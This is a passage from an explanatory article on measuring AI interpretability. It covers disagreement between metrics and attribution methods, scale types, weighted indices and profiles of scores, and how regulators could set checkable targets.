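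Noise probably explains part of the disagreement. If half the variation in each of two scores is random, the scores will correlate at only about 0.5 even if they measure the same thing. Chanin left out the noisiest measures, but those that remained still fluctuated. The rest of the disagreement may be real, since an autoencoder can be good at separating concepts and poor at reconstruction. Averaging the scores would then hide a difference that users care about.

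The most consistent measure isn't necessarily the most trustworthy. Only seven of 34 versions of the scores clearly distinguished between variants of one design. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which Karvonen and colleagues had found to be an unreliable guide to performance on other tests.

### Disagreement about a single output

Methods that explain single outputs also disagree. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called this "the disagreement problem". They compared popular methods using measures such as the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common, and found that the methods often gave conflicting answers.

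Such conflicts can occur without any method being wrong. The earlier spam filter adds 0.6 to a message's score for "prize", "winner" or both, and 0.3 for "click". Three reasonable ways of measuring importance give different results for a message containing all three words.

| Measure of importance | "prize" | "winner" | "click" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score when the word is deleted | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
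| Score with only that word | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

"Click" is the most important word by the first measure, the least important by the second, and equal to the others by the third. All three rows are correct because each measure defines importance differently. Agreement between methods doesn't prove they are correct either, because they may share a flaw, such as testing the model on unrealistic inputs. Disagreement puts rejected borrowers at risk because the lender can choose whichever method gives the most acceptable reason. Requiring lenders to use a stated definition of importance would limit that choice.

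### Why "twice as interpretable" usually has no meaning

Even a valid score may not support every kind of comparison. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished several types of scale, three of which matter here. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero point is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length, has a zero that means "none", so one value can be twice another.

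Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, because the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Rossberg and colleagues took this into account when they analysed their questionnaire. But in 2026 they averaged the ratings into one score for each input, which treats the steps as equal.

Loss recovered is more like temperature, because its zero point depends on the choice of ablation. Suppose one explanation's reconstruction of a layer raises a language model's loss from 2.0 to 2.5, and another's raises it to 3.0:

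| Loss after ablation | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 90% | 80% |
| 3.5 | 67% | 33% |

The first explanation adds 0.5 to the original loss and the second adds 1.0, whichever ablation is used. The amount of loss recovered does depend on the ablation, and with the second ablation the first explanation seems twice as good by that measure. So we can say that one explanation adds half as much loss as another, but we can say that it recovers twice as much only if everyone uses the same ablation.

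Prediction accuracy is a ratio scale if it counts only correct answers, since 80 correct answers are twice as many as 40. It is less clear which accuracy represents no understanding. Suppose one group of people correctly predicts 90% of a model's yes-or-no outputs, another group predicts 75%, and similar people given no explanation predict 70%.

| What is compared | First group | Second group | Ratio |
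|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Accuracy above guessing | 40 points | 25 points | 1.6 |
| Accuracy above people without explanations | 20 points | 5 points | 4 |

Equal gains in accuracy may not represent equal gains in understanding. A rule of thumb might raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, while raising it from 89% to 99% might require understanding all the unusual cases. Accuracy is therefore probably an ordinal measure of understanding at best.

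Bits of surprise have the strongest claim to a ratio scale. Zero bits means no surprise, so if researchers agree on which coincidences to count, 40 bits is twice 20. But the number of bits alone doesn't measure how well someone understands a model. ARC judges each total against the optimisation that went into the model, so its totals of 23 bits for the logic circuit and about 40 for the 10-parameter network don't mean that the network is only about half as well understood.

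Saying that one model is twice as interpretable as another requires a rule for converting a score into an amount of understanding, and nobody has a well-supported one. It is better to say exactly what has doubled or halved, such as the number of wrong predictions people make or the time they need to make a prediction.

### How weights decide a ranking

Many organisations want to combine several scores into one index, usually with a weighted average. Suppose model A scores 0.9 for how well people predict it and 0.4 for how faithful its explanations are, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If prediction has weight $w$ and faithfulness has weight $1-w$, A leads when

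$$0.9w+0.4(1-w)>0.6w+0.8(1-w),$$

which means that $w$ must be greater than $4/7$, or about 0.57. Someone who gives prediction 60% of the weight will choose A, and someone who gives it 50% will choose B.

The units of the scores can also change which model wins. People who build an index often rescale each score so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. A's scores then become 1 and 0, and B's become 0 and 1, so A leads whenever $w$ is above 0.5. At a weight of 0.55, rescaling changes the winner from B to A.

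Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, use a weighted index to help hospitals choose a model for patient records. They rate models on 25 items in six areas: generalisation, privacy, data efficiency, scalability, interpretability and fairness. For a model that screens patients for iron deficiency, the interpretability score is

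$$I=5c+4t+5k+5a,$$

where $c$ is how clearly the model shows which inputs mattered, $t$ is how transparent its structure is, $k$ is how consistent its explanations are for similar patients, and $a$ is how accurate its explanations of single predictions are. Each is out of 10, so the maximum is 190. Only $t$ concerns the model's structure, so 15 of the 19 units of weight go to explainability.

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues scored these four quantities from documentation and other published work instead of measuring them. They gave each model 10 for every item and subtracted a point for each relevant property that these sources didn't support. All four interpretability items depend on the same property, whether the model provides interpretable outputs or shows which inputs were important. A model therefore gets either 190 or 171, which is 100% or 90% of the maximum. These percentages would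 be the same with any weights, so the score only shows whether the sources support that one property.

The ranking depends on the weights given to the six areas. In the case study on iron deficiency, only SAINT gets full marks for interpretability, but it ranks sixth of the eight models, with 948 points out of 1,020. TabICL and TabPFN 2.5 tie for first with 966. Doubling the weights on the interpretability items would put SAINT first, by 1,138 points to 1,137. In a second case study, on heart failure, SAINT ranks last because scalability counts for more, and the interpretability weights would have to be about 2.8 times as large for it to rank first.

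Changes in the evidence can have equally large effects. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues first scored models using the developers' own papers, then revised the scores using independent studies. TabPFN v2 fell from first place in both case studies to twelfth and seventeenth out of 45, although the model itself hadn't changed. The researchers explain the revisions in enough detail for readers to check the ranking, and they say direct measurements should eventually replace their estimates. But a total such as 966 out of 1,020 still suggests much more precision than the evidence supports.

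### A profile or a single number

The alternative to an index is a profile, which reports each score separately. Karvonen and colleagues favour this approach for autoencoders because no single ideal measure exists. A profile can also settle some comparisons without weights, because if one model scores at least as well as another in every area, no choice of positive weights can put the other ahead. In the iron deficiency study, TabICL does at least as well as VIME, TabDPT and XTab in all six areas, and MediTab does at least as well as TAPTAP. A hospital that trusts the scores can drop VIME, TabDPT, XTab and TAPTAP without deciding how much privacy or interpretability matters.

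Philosophical work on explanation also supports keeping some scores separate. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. A decision tree that always gives the same outputs as a network would have perfect behavioural faithfulness but might have no explanatory faithfulness, and averaging the two scores would hide that difference.

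Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation uses regularities to describe many observations briefly. But they note that a zip file is shorter than the original and usually no easier to understand. In a companion paper, they evaluate methods by their "explanatory virtues", qualities such as simplicity that philosophers use to compare explanations. These virtues can conflict, because a simpler explanation may be less accurate. Separate scores for each virtue show this trade-off, but a combined score may hide it by giving the same total to a simple, inaccurate explanation and a complicated, accurate one.

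A profile lets a developer with eight scores advertise the one on which its model does best, and adding unreliable measures gives the developer more scores to choose from. A useful profile would therefore include only measures that were chosen before anyone saw the results and that have not failed validation, and it would report the uncertainty in each.

The best argument for a single score is that some decisions require a ranking. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues point out that a hospital choosing one model can't consider privacy, speed and interpretability in isolation. Without a score, the people choosing will still weigh these against each other, perhaps without saying how. If they state the weights explicitly, others can challenge them. The decision would be easier to check if they also published the range of weights for which the same model wins. In the example of models A and B, they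 would report that A wins only if prediction gets more than 57% of the weight.

A weighted average also lets a high score in one area compensate for a serious failure in another. This may be unacceptable in medicine, where a clear but wrong explanation is dangerous. A hospital could instead set a minimum for each score and rank only the models that meet every minimum. If the minimum for faithfulness were 0.5, model A's score of 0.4 would rule it out, however easy its outputs were to predict.

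If a regulator needs a single number to decide whether a model passes, it can use a specific measure rather than a general index of interpretability. For lenders, it could require that a minimum share of explanations correctly identify a change that would have reversed the decision, as measured on a random sample of rejected applicants. That number has a clear meaning, and a court or an auditor could check it. But lenders would have a reason to improve that score at the expense of everything it leaves out, much as autoencoder developers concentrated on reconstruction. The regulator would therefore also need to check periodically that applicants found the explanations useful.
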